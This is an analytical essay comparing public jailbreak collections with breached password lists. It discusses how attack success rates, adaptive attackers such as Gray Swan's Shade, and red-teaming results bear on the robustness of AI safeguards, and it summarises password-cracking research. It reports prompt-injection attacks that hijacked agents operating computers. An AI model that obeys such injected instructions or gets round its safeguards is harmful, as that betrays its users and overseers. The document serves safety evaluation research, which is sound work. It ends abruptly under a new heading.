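# Public jailbreak collections, breached password lists and the worst-case robustness of AI safeguards

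## Password lists, public jailbreaks and what a robustness figure measures

Safeguards are the measures companies use to try to stop their large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from giving seriously harmful help, such as help with writing ransomware. Anthropic uses several for its model Claude Fable 5. It trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers (separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests), controls who gets access, and monitors use afterwards. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks yield only one bad answer, but a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, so whoever has it can reuse it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compares it to a recipe.

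Developers test their safeguards by attacking their own systems or paying others to do it, which is called red-teaming. The results depend on the tester pool, meaning the people who took part and their skills, incentives and time. A cheaper way is to reuse existing attacks. People have shared jailbreaks openly since ChatGPT appeared, and Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 1,405 of them from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and websites for trading prompts. Those prompts date from December 2022 to December 2023 and are old now, but the set is a good example of a public collection, which is a published set of jailbreak prompts gathered from forums, contests or research papers. Many entries in such a set may share a technique, or general idea, such as asking the model to play a character, while differing in every sentence.

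Password security has dealt with this kind of material for longer. People choose passwords in similar ways, leaks expose them in bulk, and attackers use the leaked lists to break into accounts whose own passwords never leaked. A password that withstands a standard list may still fall to an attacker who guesses better. If jailbreaks work the same way, a safeguard that stops everything in a public collection may have passed a much easier test than its owner thinks. Nobody has established that this analogy holds, and testing it requires being clear about what a robustness figure measures.

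### One test, three numbers

The usual figure is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. Which of the two is counted matters a good deal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with a safety report called a system card, and has since released a successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Fable 5.1 system card includes a test of prompt injection, a close relative of the jailbreak in which an attacker hides an instruction in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and hopes the agent obeys it. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, tried to hijack the model while it operated a computer. It made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded.

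Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.07% per attempt. The two successes were in different scenarios, so the attacker got through in 2 of the 14 scenarios, or 14%. One could also report only that the safeguards failed at least once. All three statements are correct, but a reader who sees only "0.07%" will get a very different impression from one who sees "14%".

The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. On the same test, five attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5, all in one scenario. Its failure rate per attempt was higher than Fable 5.1's (0.18% against 0.07%), but it failed in fewer scenarios (1 of 14 against 2 of 14). Anthropic reasonably regards a gap this small as noise, but the same reversal could occur with larger counts.

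What connects the rate per attempt to the rate after many attempts is a short formula. If one attempt at a given request succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, then at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attack that succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01 on each attempt and is tried *K* = 392 times. Repetition alone raises the probability of at least one success to 0.98.

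The formula applies to one request at a time, though, and gives wrong results when used with an average across requests. In a parallel test on coding tasks, Shade succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. If all 40 scenarios had been equally weak, 200 attempts at each would have broken them all with near certainty. Shade broke 31, because its successes were concentrated where the system was weaker. Neither the average success rate per attempt nor the rate per request can replace the other, so a tester has to report both.

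Chouldechova and colleagues show how easily published comparisons confuse the strength of a jailbreak with the effect of repeated attempts. An earlier evaluation had put 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, once each and without a jailbreak, and the model complied with 31%. Chouldechova's team repeated each plain request 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up, and counted a request as a success if any of the 50 answers complied. The rate rose to 83%. The best jailbreak in the earlier evaluation had scored 88%, also with about 50 tries. The exact values deserve little weight, because the two experiments used different judges and some of the requests were harmless (one asked for tips on dating apps). Still, much of the jailbreak's apparent effect may have come from repeated attempts.

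That mention of judges points to a further complication. Somebody, or more often another AI model, has to decide whether each answer counts as harmful, and judges err. If the true success rate is α, the rate that a tester should expect to measure is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge overcounts failures on one system and undercounts them on the other, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The problem is worse when the true rate is near zero, where a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred produces a measured rate of about 1% for a system that almost never fails.

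Whether anyone succeeds at all is a different measure from the success rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports on a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, working as agents, to break their rules. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or 3.4%, and the average success rate by user session was 12.7%. Yet for every model, at least one attempt succeeded on each target behaviour.

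A finding that nobody succeeded depends on who the testers were and what budget they had. The firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and over 6,500 requests testing Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking and found no universal jailbreak, which is evidence about attackers with 74 hours. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, wrote of an AI system that had withstood 6,000 prompt injection attempts that those failures don't guarantee it would withstand a more sophisticated approach. By contrast, a single success is enough to show that the tested version of a system can be broken.

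### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

So far the attacker has been a given. Change the attacker and all three numbers move.

A static test uses attacks fixed in advance, and the standard example is running a public jailbreak collection against a new model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the target responds or how its defence works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that only adaptive attacks can support a claim of robustness, because a defence should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows its design and has plenty of computing power. Worst-case robustness is how well a safeguard holds against that attacker. In practice, it has to be measured for a stated budget of hours, dollars or queries.

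Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 give a rough idea of the difference. One test used a static set of 1,804 prompt injections, which Gray Swan had selected from public contests because they worked on many models. In that test's coding scenarios, an attacker with 15 tries had a 0.3% chance of success. Shade had 200 tries at each of 40 other coding scenarios and succeeded in 31 of them. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 38 of the same 40 scenarios, and 56.87% of its attempts worked, compared with 9.26% for the earlier version.

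Those numbers reflect other differences besides adaptation. The static test used other scenarios and allowed fewer tries. Gray Swan had trained both versions of Shade on the scenarios used for scoring, an advantage that real attackers seldom have, and Anthropic calls the setting highly permissive. The figures also leave out an extra layer of detectors, which cut the stronger attacker's success rate to 12.80% of attempts, though it still broke 36 scenarios. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through an older model, to which Anthropic's classifiers send suspicious requests; none came when the new model itself answered. But the comparison between the two versions of Shade is fairly clean, and it shows that a weak test can give the wrong ranking of two systems as well as the wrong level of robustness. Under the weaker attacker, Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1, with 2.68% of attempts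 succeeding against it. Under the stronger one, it looked much worse, with 90.93% succeeding.

### Where passwords come in

Password cracking has its own versions of the fixed test and the attacker who adapts. Services normally store a scrambled form of each password. An attacker who steals that file scrambles guesses in the same way and looks for matches. A beginner will load a standard tool with a breached list and a standard set of variations (add a digit, capitalise the first letter) and let it run. An experienced cracker studies the people behind the accounts and tunes the guesses to them. The correspondence looks like this:

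| Passwords | Jailbreaks | Where the likeness strains |
|---|---|---|
| Breached list: real passwords that a leak exposed | Public collection: jailbreak prompts from forums, contests or papers | The list records what the protected users chose; the collection records what attackers wrote |
| Stock cracking run: a standard tool with a standard list and rules | Static test: attacks fixed in advance | A guess is right or wrong; a model's answer needs a judge |
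| Custom cracker: someone who tunes the guesses to the target population | Adaptive attacker: someone who revises the attack as the target responds | A wrong guess reveals only that it was wrong; a half-answer can hint at what to change |

The mismatch in the top row is the serious one, because clustering helps the attacker with passwords but the defender with jailbreaks. The people being protected choose the passwords, so if thousands of them pick the same few, an attacker who knows those few can open thousands of accounts. Attackers and testers choose the jailbreaks, and if most of them use the same few techniques, a developer who knows those techniques can block most attempts.

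A test built only from well-known jailbreaks can also overstate robustness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of all jailbreak attempts use ten well-known techniques, that a developer blocks those ten completely, and that every other technique still works half the time. Attackers as a whole then succeed in 2.5% of attempts, but a test built only from the ten techniques gives a success rate of 0%. An attacker who uses other techniques succeeds 50% of the time. Stopping most attackers is a real achievement, but the 0% figure doesn't show how often the attacker who matters most will succeed.

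A guessed password opens only the accounts that use it. All users of an AI model face the same safeguards, so once a universal jailbreak circulates, anyone who can copy text can bypass them. A low average success rate across attackers is therefore less reassuring for jailbreaks than a low average across accounts is for passwords.

One part of the analogy holds despite the reversal, because it doesn't depend on who does the clustering. A password that survives a stock cracking run and a safeguard that survives a static test have both withstood a limited attacker, and in both cases people may be tempted to conclude that they would withstand a better one.

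### Three claims

The suspicion that public jailbreaks make a poor test of safeguards rests on three claims:

1. Human-written jailbreaks cluster on a limited number of techniques.
2. Publication weakens jailbreaks as test material.
3. Surviving them overstates worst-case robustness.

These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true without the other. The clustering claim is about techniques, so it depends on how often a new jailbreak uses an idea that no earlier one used. Counting different wordings or near-copies can't settle it.

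The claim about publication depends on what developers do once they learn of an attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a jailbreak of Fable 5 had led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic deployed a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Testing the model with that technique now would mainly measure how well the classifier works. Until developers respond, however, publication can make an attack more dangerous, because anyone can pick it up. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks therefore gives a technique full marks for discoverability if it is already public.

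The third claim does not follow from the other two. A safeguard trained on well-known attacks might have learned something general and stop unfamiliar ones too, in which case the static result would be about right. The third claim also does not depend on the other two. Even if jailbreaks were endlessly varied, testing on a fixed sample would still not include an attacker who watches the target and tries again.

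Human red-teaming needs separate treatment because skilled people adapt, and passwords may be a poor guide to it. Cracking a password is a search problem with a known form. The attacker knows what a candidate looks like, can rank candidates by likelihood, and can check each one mechanically. Knowing people's habits helps more than fluency. *When Intelligence Fails* (2025) compared language models that had no special training for the task with five traditional guessing strategies, some of them simple rules, and found the models fluent but ineffective. Nasr and colleagues argue that the best new attacks across computer security, including jailbreaks, come from human ingenuity, except where an attack reduces to a rather simple search. They name password cracking as one such exception.

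If they are right, a human red team may be the strongest test available, and it would be unfair to liken it to a stock password-cracking run. On a subset of their own tests in 2025, people collectively succeeded in every case, while automated search succeeded in 69%. A year later, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 38 of 40 scenarios, which suggests that the gap may be closing, at least where the attacker can train on the target scenarios beforehand.

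## How human-chosen passwords cluster and how attackers exploit it

People choose passwords they can remember, and many choose the same ones. In 2009 a breach of the gaming website RockYou exposed the passwords of 32.6 million users. The most common was "123456", which 290,729 users (about 0.9%) had chosen. "12345" came second with 79,076 users, and the tenth most common, "abc123", had 16,648. The remaining passwords form a very long tail, many of them used by only one person.

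Researchers have measured how tightly passwords cluster and how much the clustering helps an attacker. Both measurements are useful background for asking whether jailbreaks cluster in the same way.

### The shape of the distribution

The usual approach is to rank passwords from most to least common and see how quickly the frequency falls. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the item at rank *r* is proportional to 1/*r*^*s*, where *s* is a constant. For words in ordinary text, *s* is close to 1, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. If *s* were 0, every item would be equally common, which is what a security engineer would want for passwords.

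Malone and Maher (2011), in *Investigating the Distribution of Password Choices*, fitted this rule to four leaked lists.

| Leaked list | Users | Most common password | Its share of users | Fitted *s* | Exact Zipf distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computerbits (Ireland) | 1,795 | password | 1.1% | 0.23 | Rejected |
| Hotmail | 7,300 | 123456 | 0.7% | 0.25 | Rejected |
| Flirtlife (Germany) | 98,930 | 123456 | 1.4% | 0.70 | Not rejected |
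| RockYou | 32,603,043 | 123456 | 0.9% | 0.79 | Rejected |

With *s* = 0.79, the thousandth most common password is about 230 times rarer than the most common one, while with *s* = 0.23 it is only about five times rarer. More than 90% of the passwords in the two small lists are distinct, which leaves little repetition to fit a curve to, so the low *s* doesn't show that Irish computer enthusiasts choose better passwords. A statistical test also ruled out an exact Zipf distribution for three of the four lists. Malone and Maher consider Zipf's law only a passable description of the data, though a better one in the tail.

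The fitted value of *s* depends on sample size. *The science of guessing* (Bonneau, 2012) analysed a much larger sample, the passwords of 69.3 million Yahoo! users. Converted to the same scale, its estimates of *s* rise from about 0.31 for a random 100,000 of those passwords to about 0.50 for all of them. The population is the same throughout, so the rise comes from the change in sample size.

Blocki, Harsha and Zhou (2020), in *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking*, had more success with a cumulative version of the law. In their fit to the Yahoo! data, the *G* most common passwords cover a share of users equal to

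0.0211 × *G*^0.2166.

This curve fits the data closely overall (R² = 0.954), which they call the strongest evidence yet that passwords, except possibly the rarest, follow Zipf's law. The rank-and-frequency version fits only when it excludes passwords with fewer than five users.

Even the cumulative curve is inaccurate at both ends. For *G* = 1 it gives 2.1%, about twice the 1.08% that Bonneau measured for the most common Yahoo! password. At the other end, *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (Blocki and Liu, 2021) compared such curves with limits proved from the data. One curve for Yahoo! predicts that the 134 million most likely passwords cover at least 98% of users, but the true figure is at most 86%. A curve for RockYou predicts that the 34 million most likely passwords cover 96%, but the true figure is at most 87%. The paper found no conflict between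 the curves and the limits on three other lists.

The frequency of rare passwords is hard to estimate. 42.5% of the Yahoo! passwords appeared only once, and nobody can tell from a single appearance whether a password has one user in the whole world or one in every fifty million. Common passwords are much easier to measure, and fortunately they are the ones an attacker tries first.

### Measuring how hard a password is to guess

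How much the skew helps an attacker depends on the type of attack. Bonneau's doctoral thesis, *Guessing human-chosen secrets* (2012), distinguishes online guessing, where the attacker types guesses into the real login page, from offline guessing against a stolen file of scrambled passwords. A login page may allow only a few tries, whereas computing power is the only limit on an offline attacker. In either setting, the attacker may target one person or may be trawling, which means trying to open as many accounts as possible, regardless of whose they are. A trawling attacker tries the most popular password on every account, then the second most popular, and so on.

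Bonneau's measures assume an attacker who knows exactly how popular each password is. Number the passwords so that *p*₁ is the probability that a random user has the most common one, *p*₂ the second most common, and so on down. The chance that this attacker opens a random account within *G* guesses is

λ_*G* = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_*G*.

Plotted for every *G*, this is the guessing curve. Reading it the other way round, one can fix the share α of accounts that the attacker wants and ask how many guesses per account that takes. This is the α-work-factor:

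μ_α = the smallest number *n* for which λ_*n* ≥ α.

The work factor slightly overstates the effort, because an attacker stops guessing at an account once it opens. The α-guesswork corrects for this by giving the average number of guesses per account:

*G*_α = (1 − λ_μ) × μ + (1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + … + μ × *p*_μ), where μ is short for μ_α.

The first term covers the accounts that never open, each of which costs the full μ guesses. The sum in brackets covers those that do open, each of which costs only as many guesses as its password's rank. (The *G* in *G*_α stands for guesswork and has nothing to do with the number of guesses in λ_*G*.)

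All of these convert into bits, the unit engineers use for the strength of random keys, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses needed. If users picked at random from *N* equally likely strings, *G* guesses would succeed with probability *G*/*N*. So if *G* guesses succeed with probability λ_*G* against a real distribution, that distribution is as strong against that attacker as a random choice among *G*/λ_*G* strings, or lg(*G*/λ_*G*) bits, where lg is the base-2 logarithm.

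Many people would reach first for Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

*H* = −(*p*₁ lg *p*₁ + *p*₂ lg *p*₂ + …).

Suppose that four strings hold 10%, 5%, 3% and 2% of a site's users, and that the other 80% are spread evenly over 8 million strings. The four popular strings contribute about 0.8 bits to the entropy and the rest contribute 18.6, for a total of about 19.4 bits, the same as a random choice among about 700,000 strings. Yet an attacker who tries the four popular strings on every account opens 20% of them, so against this attack the site is as weak as one with lg(4/0.2) = 4.3 bits. The attack takes an average of 3.57 guesses per account, because the attacker stops once a guess works.

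After the fourth guess, each further guess opens only one account in ten million. An attacker who wants half the accounts therefore needs about 3 million guesses per account, which gives the same passwords a strength of 22.5 bits against this attack. Their entropy, 19.4 bits, doesn't measure their resistance to either attack.

Entropy is a misleading measure of how well passwords resist guessing. It is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a password when each question can cover a whole set of strings ("is it one of these four million?"). A password guesser can test only one string at a time, but can also give up on the hard accounts. Bonneau cites proofs that, for any target share of accounts below 100%, a password distribution's entropy can exceed its real strength by an arbitrarily large number of bits.

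The average number of guesses per account is also a poor measure of how well passwords resist guessing. More than twenty RockYou users appear to have had random 128-bit passwords, and they alone raise the average above 2^106 guesses, even though the first guess would have been correct for hundreds of thousands of other accounts.

Applying the guessing curve to jailbreaks would require deciding what counts as one "guess", and a jailbreak can be reworded in ways that a password can't.

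### What 70 million Yahoo! passwords showed

Yahoo! let Bonneau collect data from its live login servers for 48 hours in May 2011. A program scrambled each password together with a secret random value, and the team destroyed that value before the analysis. Bonneau never saw a password, but he could count how many users shared each one and calculate his measures from those counts alone.

Ten guesses per account would have opened about 1.8% of the accounts, which corresponds to 9.1 bits of security. Against an offline attacker who wants half of all accounts and guesses in the best possible order, the passwords provided an estimated 21.6 bits. Bonneau's rule of thumb is therefore that passwords provide under 10 bits against online guessing and about 20 bits against an optimal offline attack. The leaked RockYou passwords provided 8.9 and 19.8 bits respectively, and those of another gaming site,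 Battlefield Heroes, provided 9.8 and 20.0.

He also compared hundreds of groups of users, divided by traits such as age, language and account history. Against ten online guesses, the weakest group's passwords had 7.5 bits of strength and the strongest group's had 10.9. He stresses how little the groups differ, which is fair for online attacks. The spread was wider for offline attacks, from 17.0 bits for Indonesian speakers to 26.6 for people who had forgotten and reset their password at least five times, a nearly thousandfold difference in the work an attacker must do.

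Having more to lose made surprisingly little difference to password strength. People who had used Yahoo!'s shopping service, and so had a payment card on file, avoided the very worst passwords (10.5 bits of resistance to online guessing, compared with 9.1 for all users), but their passwords resisted offline guessing no better than anyone else's. A new sign-up form with a six-character minimum and a strength indicator added about one bit of resistance to offline guessing and almost none to online guessing.

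In *The science of password guessing*, on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Bonneau considers two explanations for why passwords cluster. People may make skewed choices whatever their motivation, or they may have fallen into the same few habits because they are tired of constantly having to create new passwords. He favours the first because the pattern is so consistent across languages and cultures, but his data can't rule out the second.

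These numbers come from 2011, from a site with few restrictions on passwords. Password managers, which generate and store random passwords, have since become more common. In *MoPE*, Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) take a 2024 collection of mostly rare, gibberish-like strings as a sign of that change. The skew in passwords people invent themselves may well be unchanged, but those passwords probably protect a smaller share of accounts now.

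Bonneau then asked how much an attacker gains by knowing who the users are. He took each group's 1,000 most popular passwords and tried them on the other groups. Lists made for the wrong language did badly. In the worst case, a Vietnamese list opened 2.1% of French speakers' accounts, while a French list opened 10.0%. But a single list of the most popular passwords across all of Yahoo! came within a factor of 2.2 (rounded to 2 in the paper's abstract) of the specialised list for every group. Its worst result was on Portuguese speakers, where it opened 5.1% of accounts and their own list opened 11.1%.

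Part of the reason is that some passwords are popular everywhere. At least 0.14% of users in every group chose the most common one. The result is limited because Bonneau tested only the first 1,000 guesses, and about four fifths of the sample spoke English, so the general list was close to an English one. Still, an attacker with a good general list gains little from knowing about the target's users. If the same were true of jailbreaks, recruiting testers from new backgrounds would turn up few new attacks. We can't tell from the password data whether it is, because people choose passwords they can remember, while red-teamers have every reason to try what others haven't.

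### From one site's list to another's users

Popular passwords overlap between websites, as they do between groups within Yahoo!, so a breached list remains useful to attackers after its own users have changed their passwords. Malone and Maher tested this by guessing the passwords on each of their four lists in order of popularity on another. After 1,000 guesses, the number of users whose passwords they had guessed varied by almost a factor of ten depending on the list they guessed from. Larger lists did better after the first hundred or so guesses, and the top million RockYou passwords included the passwords of close to 40% of users on the other sites.

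A new leak then provided a realistic test. In December 2010, somebody published 748,090 scrambled passwords from Gawker, a blogging company, that were vulnerable to this kind of attack. Guessing in RockYou's order recovered 40% of these users' passwords in fewer than a million tries. Even the small lists recovered the passwords to more than 10,000 accounts in about 1,000 tries, which took under a minute of computing time.

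An English dictionary tried in alphabetical order did far worse, and fewer than 15,000 of its more than 220,000 words appeared among the Gawker passwords. A breached list works better than a dictionary because it contains passwords people have chosen, ranked by how often they chose them.

Some of what people choose is local. "Dublin", "munster" and "computerbits" were all in the top ten at Computerbits, and "rockyou" was in the top ten at RockYou. A leak of only part of a site's passwords should therefore help an attacker against the rest of that site. Murray and Malone (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Password Dataset Distribution on Guessing*, measured this by drawing random samples from the Flirtlife list and using each sample to guess the whole list:

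| Passwords in the sample | Share of all Flirtlife accounts opened |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8–3.8% |
| 1,000 | 14–15% |
| 10,000 | about 44% |

These shares include the accounts that supplied the sample, so in the last row the attacker already had the passwords to roughly a tenth of all accounts. A leak of one password in ten still exposed about 38% of the site's other users.

To test whether local knowledge was responsible, Murray and Malone took 1,000 passwords from each of four sites and tried every sample on every site, after removing the sampled accounts from the target. On three of the sites, the site's own sample did best in every trial. On RockYou, however, two of the site's own five samples did worse at some points than most of the samples from Flirtlife, a much smaller German site. A thousand passwords are a tiny sample of RockYou's 32 million, and a site that large may also have fewer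 local habits to learn.

Attackers keep benefiting from more leaked passwords well beyond these sizes. Blocki and Liu gave an attacker about 524,000 guesses per account on a list from Neopets, another gaming site. The attacker cracked 10.7% more of the passwords with a guessing list built from ten million of the site's passwords than with one built from one million.

### Passwords that are on no list

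Trying every password on a list won't crack one that isn't on it. Crackers therefore use what they have learned from leaked passwords to generate guesses that may never have appeared in a leak.

The oldest method is the mangling rule, a fixed way of altering a known word. John the Ripper, a cracking program from the 1990s, turns "john" into "John", "J0HN" and "nhoj", among others. The Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988, had already guessed passwords with a dictionary of 350 words and a few such rules. Rules work because people alter words in predictable ways that attackers know about, such as replacing the letter O with a zero.

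Somebody has to write mangling rules and decide which to try first. A probabilistic grammar learns both from leaked passwords. It splits each password into parts, such as a run of letters followed by a run of digits, and counts how common each structure is and how common each filling is. The probability of a new password is then the product of these. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of passwords are four letters followed by four digits, that "john" makes up 1% of the four-letter parts, and that "5678" makes up 2% of the four-digit parts. Then "john5678" gets a probability of

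0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, even if the leaked list contained only "john1234" and "mike5678". The program calculates this for all combinations and guesses the likeliest first.

Markov models predict each character of a password from the few before it, without dividing the password into parts. After "passwor", for example, they assign a high probability to "d". Neural networks make the same kind of prediction but can use more of the password.

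Duan and colleagues argue that a single model trained on all passwords learns the less common structures poorly because it favors the most common ones. They sorted passwords into groups by eight features, such as length and the proportion of digits, and trained a separate model for each group. Another component selects which models to use for each guess. In offline tests, this improved the cracking rate by an average of 11% over an earlier neural network, with gains ranging from 0.5% to almost 39%.

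A grammar of password patterns is more useful for the comparison with jailbreaks than the breached lists themselves. A jailbreak's technique is something like a password's structure, and its wording is like the particular letters and digits. "john5678" would pass a check against a list that doesn't contain it, but it is easy to guess for anyone who has learned the pattern. Similarly, a new wording of a familiar technique could get past a filter that recognises only old wordings. The comparison doesn't extend to people who invent new jailbreak techniques, because a grammar only recombines parts it has already seen.

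Attackers also need more guesses when they generate them than when they take them from a list. In Malone and Maher's results, ranked lists recovered 40% of passwords in under 10 million guesses. In an earlier study they used for comparison, mangled dictionaries and Markov models needed over 100 million guesses to recover the same share, unless the training data resembled the target. A sensible cracker therefore tries the list first and generates guesses once it is exhausted. Even the best generators do much worse than an attacker who knows the true distribution of passwords.

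### One person, several sites

Attackers also benefit when one person uses the same password on several sites, because a leak at one site then lets them log in to that person's account on another. This attack is called credential stuffing, and it involves hardly any guessing.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *PassREfinder-FL*, measured password reuse in a November 2020 leak of 360 million accounts from 22,378 websites. They used email addresses to find people with accounts on more than one site, and kept only pairs of sites with at least 30 users in common. Only 26.2% of those pairs had no password reuse. This shows how widespread reuse is across sites but not how many people do it, since one person in 30 is enough for a pair to count as having reuse. The analysis also covers only breached sites whose passwords were available in plain text, and people may be less careful with their passwords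 on such sites than at their bank.

In *Measuring the Risk Password Reuse Poses for a University* (PasswordsCon, 2025), researchers matched usernames from two decades of accounts at one university to hundreds of known breaches and guessed the passwords of 32% of the accounts. Many of the reused passwords had stayed active for years. Some users had slightly changed a leaked password before reusing it, which gave partial protection. Passwords that appeared in a breach exactly as used were almost four times as likely to have been exploited as altered ones.

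Crackers also have models that start from a person's leaked password and try the most likely changes, such as adding an exclamation mark at the end. In two large password collections that Duan and colleagues used, 22% and 28% of the pairs of passwords belonging to the same person were within four single-character edits of each other.

The supply of leaked passwords keeps growing. In June 2026 Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their details have leaked, added 124 million distinct passwords from a single batch, according to *June 2026 Stealer Logs Data Breach* (2026). They came from malware that copies passwords from infected computers. Making a password long and random does not protect it from this kind of theft, and once it has leaked, an attacker can guess it on the first try for every other account that uses it.

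## Why surviving a cracking test does not show that a password is strong

A common way to audit passwords is to run a cracking program against them and treat the ones it fails to guess as strong. Researchers measured password strength the same way for decades. Bonneau lists several faults in this method, and the most relevant here is evaluator dependency, his term for how much the result depends on whether the tester's dictionary and mangling rules suit the passwords under test. If the program guesses few passwords, the users may have chosen well or the tester may have used an unsuitable dictionary or rules, and the result alone doesn't show which. A low attack success rate on a public jailbreak collection is ambiguous in the same way, because the safeguards may be robust or the collection may be poorly suited to testing them.

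### What the tester brings

Dell'Amico, Michiardi and Roudier, in *Password Strength*, tried the same dictionaries on 9,317 passwords from an Italian messaging server and 15,812 from a Finnish website. Two of the dictionaries were of nearly equal size, one in each language:

| Dictionary | Italian server's passwords guessed | Finnish site's passwords guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Italian (344,000 words) | 14.9% | 6.6% |
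| Finnish (359,000 words) | 8.5% | 20.2% |

A tester who had only the Italian or only the Finnish dictionary would conclude that the users who speak the other language choose much better passwords.

Bonneau cites this work as showing that efficiency varies by two to three orders of magnitude when testers apply language-specific dictionaries to passwords in different languages. The published dictionary results show a smaller effect of language. A dictionary is only about two to five times as efficient per guess on the site that matches its language as on the other site. Across all the dictionaries in the study, efficiency does vary roughly 700-fold on the Italian passwords and over 1,000-fold on the Finnish ones, but the most efficient is a list of 2,800 frequent passwords and the least efficient is a list of 406,000 acronyms made from memorable phrases. Short lists of common passwords always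 look efficient, because the first guesses are the most productive.

Bonneau's second case is a set of about 34,000 MySpace passwords that criminals had collected with a fake login page. In December 2006, Schneier on Security's *Real-World Passwords* estimated that a commercial cracking tool making 200,000 guesses a second would recover 23% of them in half an hour, or 360 million guesses. Dell'Amico and his co-authors later attacked the same passwords with a probabilistic grammar and recovered 13% with 1.45 million guesses and 38.5% with 41 million. They therefore reached 23% somewhere between those two counts, with between 9 and 250 times fewer guesses than the commercial tool. Bonneau puts the improvement at a hundredfold, three years after the first evaluation.

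He attributes the gain simply to a better word list, but the second team also had a grammar trained on half of the MySpace passwords, which they used to attack the other half. That training explains only part of the gain, since a grammar trained on the Italian passwords instead still recovered 31% of the MySpace set with 41 million guesses.

The number of guesses can also reverse a ranking. MySpace required at least one character that wasn't a letter, and about a fifth of its users met this rule by putting a "1" at the end. When each grammar was trained on passwords from the site it attacked, 1.45 million guesses recovered 13% of the MySpace passwords and 25% of the Italian ones, while 148 million guesses recovered 48% and 33%. The rule therefore seemed to help only against the smaller number of guesses.

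A password that survives unlimited guesses from one cracker may still be guessed by another. Dell'Amico and colleagues calculated that, even with unlimited guesses, their grammar could produce only 44% of the Italian passwords, because the rest contained words or structures it did not include. A combined attack that moved on to Markov models reached 91% after an estimated 7 × 10^16 guesses. Few attackers could make that many guesses, but other methods could guess more than four-fifths of the passwords that the grammar could never produce.

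### Professional crackers and automated tools

Researchers had generally assumed that automated tools approximate real attackers. Ur, Segreti and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Real-World Accuracies and Biases in Modeling Password Guessability*, were the first to test this against professionals. They hired KoreLogic, a firm that recovers passwords for large companies and runs a well-known cracking contest. They compared its results with four automated approaches: John the Ripper, the similar program Hashcat, a probabilistic grammar and a Markov model. The passwords came from participants in earlier studies, so the professionals could not have seen them in a leak.

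The first finding was that results depended heavily on the cracking tool's settings. The Complex set contained 3,000 passwords of at least eight characters, each with lower-case and capital letters, digits and symbols. Hashcat guessed about 2% of them with its default rules before it ran out of guesses, and 30% with rules from an experienced user. John the Ripper's share rose from under 3% to 29% when the team added rules from a cracking contest. Many published studies had used the default settings, and would have reported such passwords as nearly unbreakable.

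The professionals did better than any single tool. Within 10^14 guesses, they recovered 44% of the Complex passwords and 33% of each of two sets of longer ones. Hashcat, which ran longer than the other tools, recovered about 30% of the Complex set, a little over 20% of the first longer set and about 20% of the second. But it made fewer guesses than the professionals, so these gaps exaggerate the difference in skill.

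The professionals were often behind early on, and much of their advantage came late. On the set that required at least 12 characters and three kinds of character, all four tools were ahead of them until past 10^13 guesses, even though the analysts had studied half of that set beforehand. A defender who stopped the comparison at 10^12 guesses would have concluded that expertise doesn't help. After 10^13 guesses, an analyst wrote new rules based on the passwords recovered so far, and successes then rose sharply on all three sets. In separate trials on another 4,239 passwords, Ur's team restricted what KoreLogic could use and found that the firm's private mangling rules helped far more than its private word lists. Rewriting the rules during the attack helped further.

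Whether a single password survives a cracking test can depend on the tool. John the Ripper guessed "P@ssw0rd!" on its 801st try against the Complex set, while the grammar never guessed it. The grammar splits a password wherever the kind of character changes, so it treated this one as a string of unrelated fragments rather than a familiar word. Conversely, the grammar guessed "12345678password" after 130,555 tries, and John the Ripper never did. Of all the passwords that at least one of these two tools guessed, 51% had guess numbers that differed by more than a factor of ten, and a few differed by more than 12 orders of magnitude.

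Ur and colleagues therefore recommend the minimum-guess-number heuristic, which involves running several well-configured tools and recording the fewest guesses any of them needed to crack each password. The combined tools were a good stand-in for the professionals, who never did substantially better up to about 10^13 guesses and often did worse. By that point, the combined tools had cracked more than 40% of the Complex set. The heuristic overstates an attacker's efficiency because it counts each tool's guesses separately. Someone who ran four tools would make up to four times as many guesses as the figure suggests.

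The heuristic still estimates only what known tools can do. Every model in the pool may miss the same passwords, which the heuristic then counts as strong. Its match with one good firm in 2015 is useful evidence about attackers of that kind, but it doesn't limit what a better attacker could achieve.

### Bounding the best possible attacker

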